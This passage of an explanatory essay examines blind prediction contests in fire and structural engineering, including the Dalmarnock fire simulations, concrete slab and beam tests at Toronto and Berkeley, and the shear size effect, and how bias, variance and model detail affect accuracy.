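The direction of the errors changed as the fire developed. Rein, Jahn and Torero report in *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* that while the fire was growing, most simulations overpredicted the temperature of the hot smoke layer by 20 to 500 per cent. After flashover, most underpredicted it by 20 to 80 per cent. The early error would make an evacuation plan more cautious, but the later one could make a structure seem better able to withstand the heat than it is.

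Simulation E1 did best overall, but its accuracy varied widely depending on what was measured. It predicted the *heat release rate*, the power of the fire in watts, to within about 10 per cent. But it was badly wrong about the height of the smoke layer, and while the fire was growing it overestimated the temperature at some points by up to 200 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is also less meaningful because the measured heat release rate was itself rough. That measurement relied on the flow of air through the openings, and for the period just after flashover the estimates of air going in and gas coming out differed by as much as 53 per cent.

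### Model, inputs and users

Eight of the ten simulations used the same program, FDS4, which divides a room into small cells and calculates how gas and heat move between them. Their predicted times to flashover ranged from 80 to 850 seconds. All eight used the same equations, so most of this scatter must have come from the users' choices and input data, as Rein and colleagues also concluded.

The replica sofa is the clearest example of a bad input. All four simulations that used its measured heat release predicted flashover much too late or not at all. One reason is that the laboratory had put the sofa out after a third of it had burned. The user behind simulation C entered the curve as it stood, while others extended it to cover the rest of the sofa. But the extended curves were too slow as well, because the replica had no blanket. When researchers repeated the laboratory test with one,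 the flames got past the sofa's fire-resistant armrest. In both tests the heat grew roughly with the square of time,

*Q* = *α* · *t*²

where *Q* is the heat release rate and *t* the time, but *α* was about three times as large with the blanket. The organisers had supplied a careful measurement of a different fire.

Some teams had rightly distrusted the sofa curve because it looked too slow. Five of the six simulations that didn't use it predicted flashover at 290 seconds or earlier, mostly much earlier. The late predictions clustered around 800 seconds, when the window broke. The teams knew that time in advance, which may partly explain the cluster.

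The program also contributed to the failure. Flashover is a threshold, and when a room reaches it depends on how flames spread and how one object ignites the next. The program represented these processes worst. Because fire programs could not predict them reliably, most users supplied at least part of the heat release themselves. In simulations D2 and E1, the program calculated nearly all of the heat release, and both fires grew too fast and became too hot.

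After the fire, Rein and colleagues simulated its growth again, this time with access to all the measurements. Nobody had measured the heat release during those first five minutes, so they reconstructed it from the laboratory tests. With the original sofa curve, their model underpredicted the smoke layer's temperature by up to 50 per cent after the first 100 seconds. When they added an estimate of the blanket's heat release, the model matched the measurements to within instrument uncertainty until 200 seconds. Only the heat release differed between these two runs, so this is good evidence that it strongly affects the results.

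The error in the average temperature of the smoke layer fell from 20–500 per cent in the blind simulations to 10–50 per cent in the later ones. For temperatures at particular points, it fell from 20–800 per cent to 20–200 per cent. These figures overstate how much a better heat release curve improves predictions, because they compare many teams working blind with one team that repeatedly adjusted many parameters until the results were acceptable. Rein and colleagues also mention a later trial, on a fire in a small hotel room, in which the predictions varied widely even though the modellers had the measured heat release.

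In the later work on Dalmarnock, the team also tried cells of 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres, and results from the two largest sizes agreed better with the measurements. Smaller cells normally bring a program closer to the exact solution of its equations, so the coarse cells probably did better because their numerical error offset some other error. These runs used the sofa curve without the blanket, which supplied too little heat, and the coarse cells may have partly compensated for that.

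### Right answers from wrong models

The contest that Schwer criticised, on reinforced concrete slabs under an air blast, offers more direct evidence of such offsetting errors. The US Army's engineering research centre exposed slabs about 1.6 metres long and 10 centimetres thick to blasts of two strengths, and 54 entries from 11 countries predicted how far the centre of each slab would move. Some entrants used finite-element models, which divide a slab into many small pieces, and others used single-degree-of-freedom models, which treat the whole slab as one mass on a spring.

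The laboratory repeated the test with the stronger blast, and the two slabs moved in nearly the same way. But the finite-element predictions of the largest movement ranged from 99 per cent too large to 38 per cent too small, and underestimates are the dangerous errors for a designer.

One cause may be that the organisers left out the tensile strength of the concrete. A slab that bends under a blast stretches on the far side, and concrete cracks easily when stretched, so tensile strength largely determines how the slab fails. The laboratory had tested the concrete in detail in compression, under confining pressures of up to 600 megapascals, but gave no figure for tension. None of the finite-element modellers who presented their work afterwards seem to have used the compression data either. They preferred concrete models in which every property is calculated from the ordinary compressive strength.

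Schwer asked four of the presenters, who had all used the same software, to share their models. The two from universities refused or didn't reply. The two from industry sent theirs, and these were the models that became less accurate once someone corrected their errors. A steel bar gets thinner as it stretches, and the software required the force divided by the bar's current cross-sectional area (true stress). The modellers had instead entered the force divided by the original area (engineering stress), which is lower. They had also let the bars stretch further before breaking than the test data supported. Another error was in the values for concrete cracking, which differed from those in a standard European reference.

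A wrong model can give a right answer if its mistakes cancel. Suppose one mistake multiplies the predicted movement by 1.25 and another multiplies it by 0.8. The prediction is still correct, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the modeller corrects only the first mistake, the prediction becomes 20 per cent too small. The improved model looks worse, and a modeller who judges by the fit alone will be tempted to put the mistake back. But the mistakes may not cancel when the uncorrected model is used for a thicker slab or a longer blast. If the first mistake then multiplies the movement by 1.6 and the other still by 0.8, the prediction will be 28 per cent too large.

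Schwer therefore distinguishes a model's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the experiment, from its correctness. He suggests three ways to check correctness: comparing several measured quantities, having someone else inspect the inputs and assumptions, and comparing the detailed outputs of different models. The slab contest made all three difficult. The slabs apparently carried strain gauges, but the organisers did not report the readings. Some entrants did not write the requested report, and the organisers could not share the reports they did receive because they had never asked for permission to do so. They later took down the contest's website.

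### The joint that gave way

The 2023 TU Delft contest let people find out what had gone wrong for at least one team. The university tested two large concrete beams modelled on girders in older Dutch bridges. Builders make such girders in a factory, set them in place and then cast a top layer of concrete on them. The joint between the old and new concrete is weaker than the concrete on either side.

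This joint cracked in both tests. In the first beam, the load dropped sharply when the girder and the top layer stopped acting as one piece, then rose again until the concrete in the girder was crushed. This gave two peak loads. The organisers at TU Delft counted the first because the beam had lost its structural integrity at that point, but they also calculated an alternative score that accepted either peak. The top three entries got the same points under both methods.

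Cervenka and colleagues had assumed that the two layers were firmly connected. They overestimated the strength of the first beam by 69 per cent and that of the second by only 8 per cent. The assumption did less harm for the second beam because the steel loops across its joint were 12 millimetres thick instead of 6, which gave each loop four times the cross-section. Their model included the prestressing cables, the ordinary reinforcement and the changing strength of the concrete as it aged, but these details could not make up for the missing joint, just as measuring the plastic more carefully could not help the ruler model that left out bending.

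When the team put a weak joint into the model, the result for the first beam agreed very well with the test. By then they knew the test result and could choose how weak to make the joint, so the weak joint explains the error but does not show that they would have predicted the strength correctly. Their original model had shown a crack in roughly the right place, along the top of the girder, but at far too high a load, so a convincing picture of the damage is poor evidence that the predicted strength is right.

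Better inputs don't always prevent this sort of mistake. In another contest, on a beam of concrete mixed with steel fibres, the organisers supplied results from bending tests on small samples and broke two beams instead of one. Cervenka and colleagues still overestimated the strength by 30 per cent and predicted that the beam would fail by bending, but it failed in shear, along a diagonal crack. They had fitted the model's behaviour in tension to the samples but left the settings for shear across a crack at their default values.

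### A whole hospital and its parts

A model can predict the behaviour of a whole structure well but the behaviour of its parts badly. In December 2020, researchers at E-Defense, an earthquake laboratory in Japan, shook a full-size steel hospital made up of two buildings. One stood on ordinary foundations and the other on isolators, flexible supports that reduce how much of the ground's movement reaches the building. *2020 Blind Prediction Competition for Integrated Complex Structural and Nonstructural Assessment* (Kurata, Gipson and colleagues, 2022) reports on the accompanying prediction contest. Of the 81 teams that registered, 18 submitted predictions for the structure.

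Predictions of overall behaviour were mostly accurate. Several teams predicted the acceleration of the roof almost exactly, and predictions of the sideways movement between floors were also good for the building on ordinary foundations. The teams did not predict the behaviour of individual components well, including the rotation at the foot of a column, even though the organisers had given them results from earlier tests on the main components. Kurata and colleagues illustrate these findings with the most accurate predictions, so their examples represent the leading teams better than the typical one.

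One likely reason for the difference is that the movement of a whole building depends on its total mass and stiffness, so errors in individual parts can average out. The rotation at the foot of one column depends on when that particular connection starts to yield, so an error there has no others to offset it. An accurate roof acceleration may be enough to judge whether a water tank on the roof will stay in place, but it is not enough to decide whether a column needs repair.

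The choice of measure mattered here too. In a second phase, after the organisers had released the recorded accelerations, the winning team predicted the damage to incubators and dialysis machines very well, but not how they moved from moment to moment. The damage classes were so broad that a machine that slid 5 centimetres and one that slid 15 belonged to the same class, so a model could be wrong about the distance by a factor of three and still predict the right class.

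### Simple models against detailed ones

The slab contest is only weak evidence for the claim, sometimes drawn from such contests, that simple models beat detailed ones. Schwer wrote that the single-degree-of-freedom models "appeared" to perform better, but nobody presented a direct comparison. He also cautioned that engineers usually calibrate such models to similar experiments, so the models may have done well because they already contained the results of many slab tests. The successful finite-element modellers had typically submitted a simple model as well, and Schwer suspected that they had tuned the finite-element model to match it.

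A 2018 contest on steel columns scored simple and comprehensive models separately, so it could not show which kind was better. The contest was part of a research project called ATC-106, in which a laboratory in San Diego pushed heavy columns back and forth while loading them from the ends. Applied Technology Council's *NIST–ATC Blind Prediction Contest on Deep, Wide-Flange Structural Steel Beam-Columns* lists 15 entries in the "simple" category and 11 in the "comprehensive" one. Entrants in the comprehensive category also had to predict how much energy the columns would absorb and how much they would shorten.

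The label "simple" was also misleading, because the winners of both categories used Abaqus, a general program for detailed finite-element analysis. For a second round, the organisers barred three-dimensional finite-element software from the simple category and added a separate category for it. They also released the measurements from one of the three columns and asked for new predictions of the other two, to find out how much calibration on one column reduces the uncertainty about others. A team from the Swiss university EPFL won the comprehensive category in both rounds, according to EPFL's *RESSLab wins the First Award of the NIST-ATC Blind Analysis Contest* (2018). Winning twice suggests skill, though less strongly than if the second round had used new columns.

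Other trials give mixed evidence on whether simpler models predict better. In 2022 researchers at Louvain in Belgium tested two U-shaped concrete walls. In both cases the winning team used a model that replaces solid concrete with a framework of beams and diagonal bars, and another team using the same kind of model came second for one of the walls (UC San Diego, 2022). This framework is much simpler than a fine mesh of solid pieces. But one of the winners had helped to develop the model, so their experience may have mattered more than its simplicity. In the contest with 29 printed structures, a highly detailed model made the most accurate predictions, according to Ghezelbash and colleagues, who built it.

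Luck makes single contests even harder to interpret. Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, call such contests essentially a lottery. They estimated the chance that someone who knew only the concrete's compressive strength would come within 2.7 per cent of the failure load of a giant beam at Berkeley, as the winner had done. Their best estimate was 0.9 per cent. At that rate, at least one of 59 independent entrants would come that close about 41 per cent of the time. Their estimates ranged from 0.14 to 8.46 per cent, which would put the chance of such a winner anywhere from 8 to nearly 100 per cent. Cervenka and colleagues had won an earlier contest over a similar beam in Toronto, but missed by more than 20 per cent at Berkeley. They concluded that the most accurate predictions in such contests are usually "lucky shots".

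A contest can show that a simple model was accurate enough in a particular test, or that a detailed one was not, which disproves the idea that detail guarantees accuracy. It can't show that a model succeeded because it was simple when the entrants also differed in skill, in their guesses about missing inputs and in how much they had calibrated their models beforehand. To separate these causes, the same people would have to build a simple and a detailed model from the same inputs and test both on many structures with one scoring rule.

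The Dalmarnock trial contains something close to such a pair. Simulations A1 and A2 both based the fire's early heat on the same test of a different sofa. A1 used CFAST, a simple model that treats each room as a layer of hot smoke above a layer of cooler air, and ran in well under a minute. A2 used the more detailed FDS4 with 5-centimetre cells, covered only the living room and took 153 hours. A2 predicted the time of flashover almost exactly, while A1 was more than nine minutes late. A1 was closer on the highest smoke temperature, with an error of 40 degrees, while A2 was 250 degrees too low.

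## How one missing nonlinear feature spoils a prediction

In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto broke a strip of concrete slab 4 metres deep. Of two design formulas short enough to work out by hand, one gives a prediction for the strip that is nearly four times too high, and the other is within about 1 per cent. The main reason is that only the accurate formula has a term for the slab's size. The case therefore shows the value of a single mechanism more clearly than contests in which the models differ in dozens of ways.

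### The slab and the small beam

Tall buildings often stand on a single very thick slab. The one under the Wilshire Grand tower in Los Angeles is 5.4 metres thick. To save time on site, builders traditionally make such slabs thick enough to do without stirrups. A slab without stirrups can fail in shear, with little or no warning, when a diagonal crack splits it and one part slides past the other. *Shear brilliance*, a University of Toronto news item about the test, gives the example of the De la Concorde overpass in Quebec, which collapsed in 2006.

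The Toronto specimen was 250 millimetres wide and represented a slice through a much wider slab. It weighed 48 tonnes and rested on supports 19 metres apart. A hydraulic jack pressed down on it 12 metres from one support and 7 metres from the other. Only the shorter side had stirrups. The researchers broke the longer side first, clamped it together with steel bars and then broke the shorter one. They also used the same concrete to make a 227-kilogram beam, 300 millimetres deep, with similar proportions to the longer side and about the same share of steel.

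The longer side failed when the jack pressed with 685 kilonewtons, the weight of about 70 tonnes. The small beam failed at 94.8 kilonewtons. Engineers compare members of different sizes by their average shear stress, which is the shear force divided by the width and by the *effective depth*, *d*, the distance from the top of the member to the centre of the steel near the bottom. This stress was 1.03 megapascals (newtons per square millimetre) when the small beam failed and 0.365 when the large strip did. Anyone who had treated the small beam as a scale model and assumed the same failure stress would have overestimated the large strip's shear strength by a factor of 2.8.

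### Why a deeper slab fails at a lower stress

Engineers call this fall in failure stress the *size effect* in shear. It comes about in four steps:

1. The slab bends under the load, its lower side stretches and vertical cracks open there. Near the bottom the steel keeps the cracks close together, but only some of them reach the middle of the depth, so they are further apart there. In a deeper slab this spacing is larger.
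2. The concrete between two cracks hardly stretches, so each crack has to take up the stretching of the whole distance to the next. Its width is roughly the strain (the stretch per unit of length) times the spacing. If two slabs have the same strain and one is twice as deep, its cracks at mid-depth will be about twice as wide.
3. The faces of a crack are rough, and they interlock and pass shear force across it. As the crack widens, they touch less and can pass less force.
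4. When a crack becomes too wide to carry the stress that the load demands, its faces slip and the slab fails. A deeper slab reaches this point at a lower stress because its cracks are wider.

The third step is the nonlinear one. *Modified compression field theory*, which Frank Vecchio and Michael Collins published at Toronto in 1986, gives the largest shear stress that a crack can carry as

*v* = 0.18√*f* / [0.31 + 24*w* / (*a* + 16)]

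Here *f* is the compressive strength of the concrete in megapascals, *w* is the width of the crack in millimetres, and *a* is the size of the largest stones in the concrete, also in millimetres. In the Toronto concrete, *f* was about 43 and *a* was 14. A crack 0.2 millimetres wide could therefore carry about 2.5 megapascals, while a crack 3.3 millimetres wide could carry only 0.4. Where the large strip began to fail, the crack had to carry about 0.4 megapascals to support the load and the strip's own weight. Just after the peak load, the researchers measured widths of up to 4.5 millimetres along the crack that failed.

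The two specimens also bear out the earlier steps:

| | Small beam | Large strip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective depth** | 264 mm | 3,840 mm | 14.5 times larger |
| **Largest crack spacing at mid-depth** | 210 mm | 2,610 mm | 12.4 times larger |
| **Widest crack shortly before failure** | 0.20 mm | 0.90 mm | 4.5 times larger |
| **Average shear stress at failure** | 1.03 MPa | 0.365 MPa | 2.8 times smaller |

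Crack width grew less than crack spacing because the large strip failed at about a third of the stress, before its steel had stretched as far. Dividing 12.4 by 2.8 gives 4.4, almost exactly the measured increase in width.

### Two equations

The American building code of 2014 gives the shear stress at which a member without stirrups fails as

*v* = 0.16√*f* + 17.2 *ρ* · *Vd* / *M*

*ρ* is the area of the steel divided by the product of the member's width and effective depth. *V* is the shear force at the place being checked, and *M* is the bending moment there, which measures how strongly the load bends the member. *Vd*/*M* depends on the member's proportions and the position of the load but not on the member's size. The formula therefore gives the same failure stress for a beam enlarged tenfold in every direction as for the original.

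An American committee published this formula in 1962 after ten years of research and many tests. The committee knew that a member gets weaker as its steel stretches more. In a discussion of the committee's work, the engineer Johannes Moe suggested that this happens because wider cracks transmit less shear. But nobody realized that deep members have wider cracks than shallow ones even when their steel stretches no more. The tests could hardly have revealed this because the average effective depth of the specimens was only 340 millimetres. Even decades later, only 4 per cent of shear tests had used members with an effective depth of more than a metre.

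The Canadian code and the American standard for highway bridges use a formula based on the Toronto theory. In metric units it is approximately

*v* = 0.17√*f* · [2.25 / (1 + 1,500*ε*)] · [1,270 / (965 + *s*)]

The first bracket contains the strain at mid-depth, *ε*, and the second contains the effective spacing of the cracks there, *s*, in millimetres. Together they represent the width of the cracks. Like the older formula, this one uses the square root of the concrete's strength, but it corrects that term for strain and size.

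With a spacing of about 300 millimetres, the size term equals 1 and has no effect. For the large strip, *s* is 4 metres under the rules, and the size term falls to 0.26. The strain term partly offsets this drop, because a slab that fails early has less strain.

Stirrups hold the cracks together, so for members with enough closely spaced stirrups the Canadian rules set *s* to 300 millimetres, which removes the size effect from the formula. The tests roughly support this. Among specimens with an effective depth of 1.89 metres, one without stirrups reached 47 per cent of the strength predicted by the 2014 American code, and one with stirrups reached 73 per cent. Like sideways bending in the ruler, the size effect matters only under some conditions.

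### The predictions

The 2014 American formula predicts that the longer side of the strip will fail at 2,615 kilonewtons, or 382 per cent of the actual load. The Canadian formula predicts 675 kilonewtons, or 99 per cent. The American overestimate is especially bad because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the formula sits near the lower edge of the test results, which gives it a hidden safety margin.

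The size of the error depends on which load is compared. The 382 per cent refers only to the load from the jack. The slab also carries its own weight, which uses up part of its strength before the jack applies any load. For the total shear force, the American formula is about 2.6 times too high. The 382 per cent matters to an engineer who wants to know how much load a building can add to its foundation, but an engineer comparing theories of concrete may prefer the figure for total shear force.

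Before the test, the university invited about 350 research groups and engineers to predict the strength of the slab. The 66 entries ranged from 250 to 3,773 kilonewtons. Half of them were between 1.5 and 5.5 times the actual load, which is an unsafe overestimate. Evan Bentz, who supervised the experiment with Collins, blamed a lack of knowledge and inconsistencies between countries' building codes. The major codes agree almost exactly on a member's bending strength, but their predictions of shear strength in a thick slab can differ by a factor of three.

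In 2019 the American code added a size term. The new formula predicts 394 kilonewtons, 58 per cent of the load at which the strip failed. It is safe but far less accurate than the Canadian formula, so a model has to include the right mechanism in about the right form.

### Who won in Toronto

Sources disagree about which method won the contest. Xu and colleagues write that the winner used cross-section analysis, which calculates the strains and forces on single slices of a beam and leaves out *fracture mechanics*, the theory of how cracks grow. But Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that the organisers chose their finite-element entry as the overall winner. Their entry used fracture mechanics and predicted 745 kilonewtons, which was 9 per cent too high.

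The second account is more credible because Cervenka and colleagues took part in the Toronto contest, give their prediction and cite the organisers' report. Xu and colleagues studied only the later Berkeley contest in detail, and they neither name the Toronto winner nor give the winning prediction. The Toronto contest covered both sides of the slab, so another entry may still have come closer on one of them.

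The winning finite-element model contained the same formula for the shear stress that a crack can carry, which matters more for the question of mechanism. The model had no separate term for size. The size effect followed from its calculations of where cracks would open and how wide they would become. The model also predicted that the small beam would fail at 92.4 kilonewtons, and it failed at 94.8. The Canadian formula and the finite-element model differ enormously in detail, but both make a crack weaker as it widens, and both predicted the large strip's strength to within 10 per cent.

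The 9 per cent error was still partly luck. After the contest, Cervenka and colleagues changed the size and type of the elements in their model and got strengths from 603 to 906 kilonewtons. The finest mesh, with 50-millimetre elements, did worse than the meshes with 100- or 200-millimetre elements. When they let the concrete's resistance to cracking vary randomly from place to place, 32 simulations gave strengths from 544 to 907 kilonewtons.

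### The objection from Berkeley

The 2021 Berkeley test was very similar. The beam was 3.56 metres deep, with a span of 21 metres and stirrups on one side only. Lawrence Burkett won the contest with a spreadsheet and Response 2000, Bentz's program for cross-section analysis. Burkett's prediction was 2.7 per cent too high for the side without stirrups and 9.8 per cent too low for the side with them. A reader might conclude that simple cross-section analysis is better than a detailed finite-element model.

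Xu and colleagues reject that conclusion. As in other concrete contests, the organisers had not given entrants the concrete's tensile strength or its *fracture energy* (the energy it takes to open a crack). Finite-element models need both values, and laboratories can measure them cheaply by standard methods. Entrants also had no measurements of *creep*, the slow extra deformation of concrete under a lasting load, which matters when a test takes days.

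To show how much the missing inputs matter, Xu and colleagues gave one finite-element model three sets of parameters. All three sets match the same compressive strength, and the researchers consider them equally realistic. The beam without stirrups actually failed at about 494 kilonewtons.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tensile strength** | 1.34 MPa | 1.87 MPa | 2.25 MPa |
| **Fracture energy** | 25.6 J/m² | 44.9 J/m² | 64.7 J/m² |
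| **Predicted load without stirrups** | 511 kN | 673 kN | 884 kN |
| **Error** | 3% | 36% | 79% |
| **Predicted load with stirrups** | 2,298 kN | 2,455 kN | 2,529 kN |
| **Error** | 3% | 10% | 14% |

An entrant who knew only the compressive strength had no way to choose between the three simulations. Pictures of the cracks would not have helped, because the cracks look much alike in all three.

The inputs matter far more on the side without stirrups, where the highest prediction is 73 per cent above the lowest. On the side with stirrups the difference is only 10 per cent, because the steel carries much of the load that the cracked concrete would otherwise carry. A missing measurement therefore harms the prediction most when it describes the mechanism that controls the failure.

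Xu and colleagues chose the first set because it fitted the test, and they admit that such a fit doesn't validate their model. They claim only that a poor finite-element prediction in the contest doesn't refute the method. That is fair, but their best set also raises a doubt. For the same beam, the default values in the software of Cervenka and colleagues are a tensile strength of 2.4 megapascals, nearly twice that in Set 1, and a fracture energy of 135 joules per square metre, more than five times that in Set 1. With these defaults, and without any shrinkage of the concrete, the software came within 12 per cent of the failure load, counting the beam's own weight. Two finite-element models can need very different values for the same concrete to get nearly the same answer. In at least one of them, the parameter values must be making up for some other error.

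The entry that Cervenka and colleagues submitted was about 25 per cent too low on the same basis. They trace most of the error to an assumption that the concrete would shrink by 0.15 millimetres per metre as it dried, which alone lowered the predicted strength by about a quarter.

### How lucky was the winner?

Xu and colleagues' best estimate of the chance of a prediction as close as Burkett's was 0.9 per cent. They took the nine beams deeper than 1.75 metres from a database of 784 tests and divided each beam's strength by the value from a general formula. The resulting ratios had a coefficient of variation of 22 per cent. The team then adjusted the average ratio for the greater depth of the Berkeley beam and, assuming a normal distribution, calculated how often a strength would fall within 2.7 per cent of the measured one.

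The estimate probably overstates how lucky the winner was. With a scatter of 22 per cent, the chance would be about 10 per cent for a result in the middle of the distribution. The estimate is much lower because the Berkeley beam lies far out in the tail, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to its unusually small share of steel. A predictor whose method handled low steel content better would have had a better chance.

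The calculation also assumes that no method's predictions can scatter less than the database does. In 20 Toronto tests, the ratio of measured strength to the strength predicted by the Canadian code had a coefficient of variation of only 8.7 per cent. With that much scatter and no bias, about one prediction in four would come within 2.7 per cent. That fraction is too high, because all 20 specimens came from one laboratory and one concrete supplier, while the database covers concretes from all over the world. The true chance is probably between this estimate and the earlier one, but even a one-in-four chance of coming that close by luck would be too high for a single test to rank the methods.

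Luck also affects cross-section analysis. A very heavy beam carries much more shear near its supports than near the middle, so the answer depends on which slice the engineer checks. For the Toronto slab, Xu and colleagues found that a small shift in this position could turn one design formula's poor prediction into a perfect one. The Canadian formula's 99 per cent therefore deserves some caution too, although the formula was published before the test, so nobody could have tuned it to the result.

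Xu and colleagues accept the size effect, use it in their own estimate and say that the two giant tests confirmed it. They object to judging a formula by one test and recommend instead checking its trend against beams of different sizes made from the same concrete.

### Beyond the tested depths

The Toronto laboratory has built up a series of roughly that kind. The table gives the ratio of observed to predicted strength for specimens without stirrups and with concrete of ordinary strength, so a ratio below 1 means that the formula is unsafe:

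| Effective depth | American code of 2014 | Canadian code |
|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 225 mm | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 450 mm | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 925 mm | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 1,400 mm (two tests) | 0.55 and 0.61 | 0.98 and 1.09 |
| 1,890 mm | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 3,840 mm | 0.38 | 1.01 |

The American ratios fall steadily with depth, while the Canadian ones stay close to 1. This pattern is much stronger evidence than the 4-metre test alone, because a lucky guess about one slab cannot produce the right trend over a 35-fold range of depths.

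Someone who had tested only shallow members might well have picked the wrong formula. For the nine specimens in the series that have no stirrups and are no deeper than 450 millimetres, the average ratio is 0.99 for the American formula and 1.15 for the Canadian one, so the American formula, which lacks the size term, looks less biased. Its larger scatter hints at a problem, with a coefficient of variation of 0.11 compared with 0.04 for the Canadian formula, but a committee with a mixed collection of concretes could easily have attributed that to the material. More tests at the same depths would have made the American formula look more reliable without making it any safer for a thick slab.

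The accurate methods all accounted for the way cracks lose strength as they widen. Their accuracy wasn't due to simplicity, since both formulas fit on one line and the one that failed is slightly shorter. The winning finite-element model was far more detailed than either formula but less accurate on the large strip than the Canadian one, though one strip isn't enough to tell which of the two is better in general. The detailed model needed more information to account for the loss of strength, and its users had to guess when that information was missing.

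Knowing the mechanism doesn't settle how far one can extrapolate either. Xu and colleagues favour a size effect based on the energy that a growing crack releases, in which strength falls in proportion to

1 / √(1 + *d*/*d*₀)

where *d*₀ is a constant. For very deep members, each doubling of the depth then lowers the failure stress by about 29 per cent. In the Canadian formula each doubling eventually halves it. Both curves can pass near the same tests and still separate at greater depths.

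The Wilshire Grand foundation is deeper than the Toronto strip. For a slab of that depth without stirrups, the 2014 American formula gives 3.8 times as much strength as the Canadian one. The tower's designers allowed for the size effect, but they had to extrapolate the trend past the deepest test.

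## Why added detail can help or harm accuracy

The Toronto slab example does not show what a large finite-element model gains from its extra detail. Detail can bring a model closer to the real system, but someone must measure or guess the properties of each new part, and wrong guesses shift the prediction. Statisticians have a standard way to add up these gains and losses.

### Bias, variance and noise

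Suppose many teams build the same kind of model to predict one outcome. Each team has its own test data and makes its own guesses about missing inputs, so each gets a different prediction, *p*. Call the average of all their predictions *m*. The outcome also varies a little whenever someone repeats the test, so write it as *y* = *f* + *e*, where *f* is the average outcome and *e* is random noise that averages zero. The error of one team is then

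*y* − *p* = (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *p*) + *e*

Squaring this gives the square of each part, plus products of different parts. The part *f* − *m* is a fixed number, while *m* − *p* and *e* both average zero. If *m* − *p* and *e* are also independent of each other, all the products average zero and drop out:

average of (*y* − *p*)² = (*f* − *m*)² + average of (*m* − *p*)² + average of *e*²

The left side is the *mean squared error*. Its square root is the root-mean-square error, which has the same units as the prediction. The right side adds the squared bias, the *variance* of the predictions and the irreducible noise, which no model can remove.

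A team making a blind prediction can't know the noise in the coming test, so *p* is independent of *e*. A team that tunes its model to the result also fits some of the noise, so *p* becomes correlated with *e* and the error looks smaller than it will be next time. Tuning understates the error most for detailed models, because they are more flexible and can fit the noise more closely.

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. Four models predict the strength of a beam in kilonewtons, and the noise is zero:

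| Model | Bias | Spread | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple, without the key mechanism** | 60 | 5 | 60.2 |
| **Simple, with the key mechanism** | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| **Detailed, with poorly known parameters** | 2 | 15 | 15.1 |
| **Detailed, with good data** | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |

The spread is the square root of the variance, so the error for the simple model with the mechanism is √(10² + 5²) = 11.2. Adding the key mechanism cuts the error by more than four-fifths. Adding detail then removes most of the remaining bias, but with poorly known parameters it raises the total error by a third. Better data on the same parameters makes the detailed model the most accurate of the four. The detailed model's spread has to fall below 11 for it to be more accurate than the simple model with the mechanism.

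A detailed model without the key mechanism might have a bias of 60 and a spread of 15, for an error of 61.8, which is worse than any model in the table. Noise also limits how much detail can improve accuracy. If repeated tests of the beam varied by 10 kilonewtons, the best model's error would be 11.4 and the simple one's 15.0, so the added detail would reduce the error by much less.

In practice, people rarely see bias and variance separately, because a single team usually makes a single prediction. The Dalmarnock fire simulations showed some of the variance, since eight simulations with the same program predicted flashover times between 80 and 850 seconds.

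### Effective dimensions

Without outcomes to compare with, modellers can't measure a model's bias, but they can still study the spread of its estimates. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, argue that added detail usually increases this spread. They count a model's *effective dimensions* (the parameters that matter and the depth of the interactions between them) rather than all its parameters, because many parameters in a large model hardly affect the result.

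The calculation begins by giving each uncertain parameter a range of plausible values and running the model many times with random combinations. The analyst then divides the variance of the output into shares. *S*₁ is the share due to varying parameter 1 alone, and *S*₁₂ is the extra share that appears only because parameters 1 and 2 vary together. With three parameters,

*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + *S*₁₂ + *S*₁₃ + *S*₂₃ + *S*₁₂₃ = 1

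A parameter's total effect, *T*, is the sum of all the shares in which it appears. Two numbers then describe the model:

- *k*ₜ is the number of parameters with a total effect above 5 per cent.
- *k*ₛ is the order of interaction needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. It is 1 if the parameters act separately, 2 if pairs matter, and so on.

If a model multiplies two independent quantities whose standard deviations are half their means, each quantity alone accounts for 44 per cent of the variance in the result and their interaction for the other 11 per cent (after rounding). Both quantities matter, so *k*ₜ is 2. Their separate shares add up to only 89 per cent, so *k*ₛ is also 2. The standard deviation of the result is 75 per cent of its mean, rising to 98 per cent with three such quantities and 120 per cent with four.

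If the model adds four such quantities of equal size instead of multiplying them, the figure falls to 25 per cent, because errors in different parts tend to cancel. The model still has four influential parameters, but they don't interact. This fits Puy and colleagues' view that *k*ₛ matters most. They also generated more than two million artificial models and found that uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters and the order of interactions. Even with the number of parameters fixed at 15, adding interactions raised uncertainty.

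They then examined models from three fields:

- **Energy.** A 1987 test model follows radioactive material from a waste repository through a buffer and the rock to people who drink contaminated water. *k*ₜ rises from 1 at the waste to 2 in the buffer, 5 in the rock and 6 at the surface, and *k*ₛ rises from 1 to at least 4. The largest jump in uncertainty comes where the material enters the rock.
- **Agriculture.** A model of irrigation starts from the water that a reference crop such as grass loses to the air. There are about 50 equations for this loss, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When the model picked one of these two at random in each run, the effective dimensions rose only slightly, but the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone.
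- **Epidemics.** Three models move people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. The simplest has a *k*ₛ of 2. A version with vaccination has a *k*ₛ of 3 but almost the same uncertainty. A version that distinguishes several vaccination strategies reaches at least 4 for some groups, and its later predictions are clearly more uncertain.

Finland's guide limits the dose to people. Puy and colleagues conclude from the repository model that regulators should instead limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which would make compliance easier to show. But the regulator would still have to work out the dose that leakage leads to in order to decide how much is acceptable, so the uncertainty would move from the operator's calculation to the regulator's.

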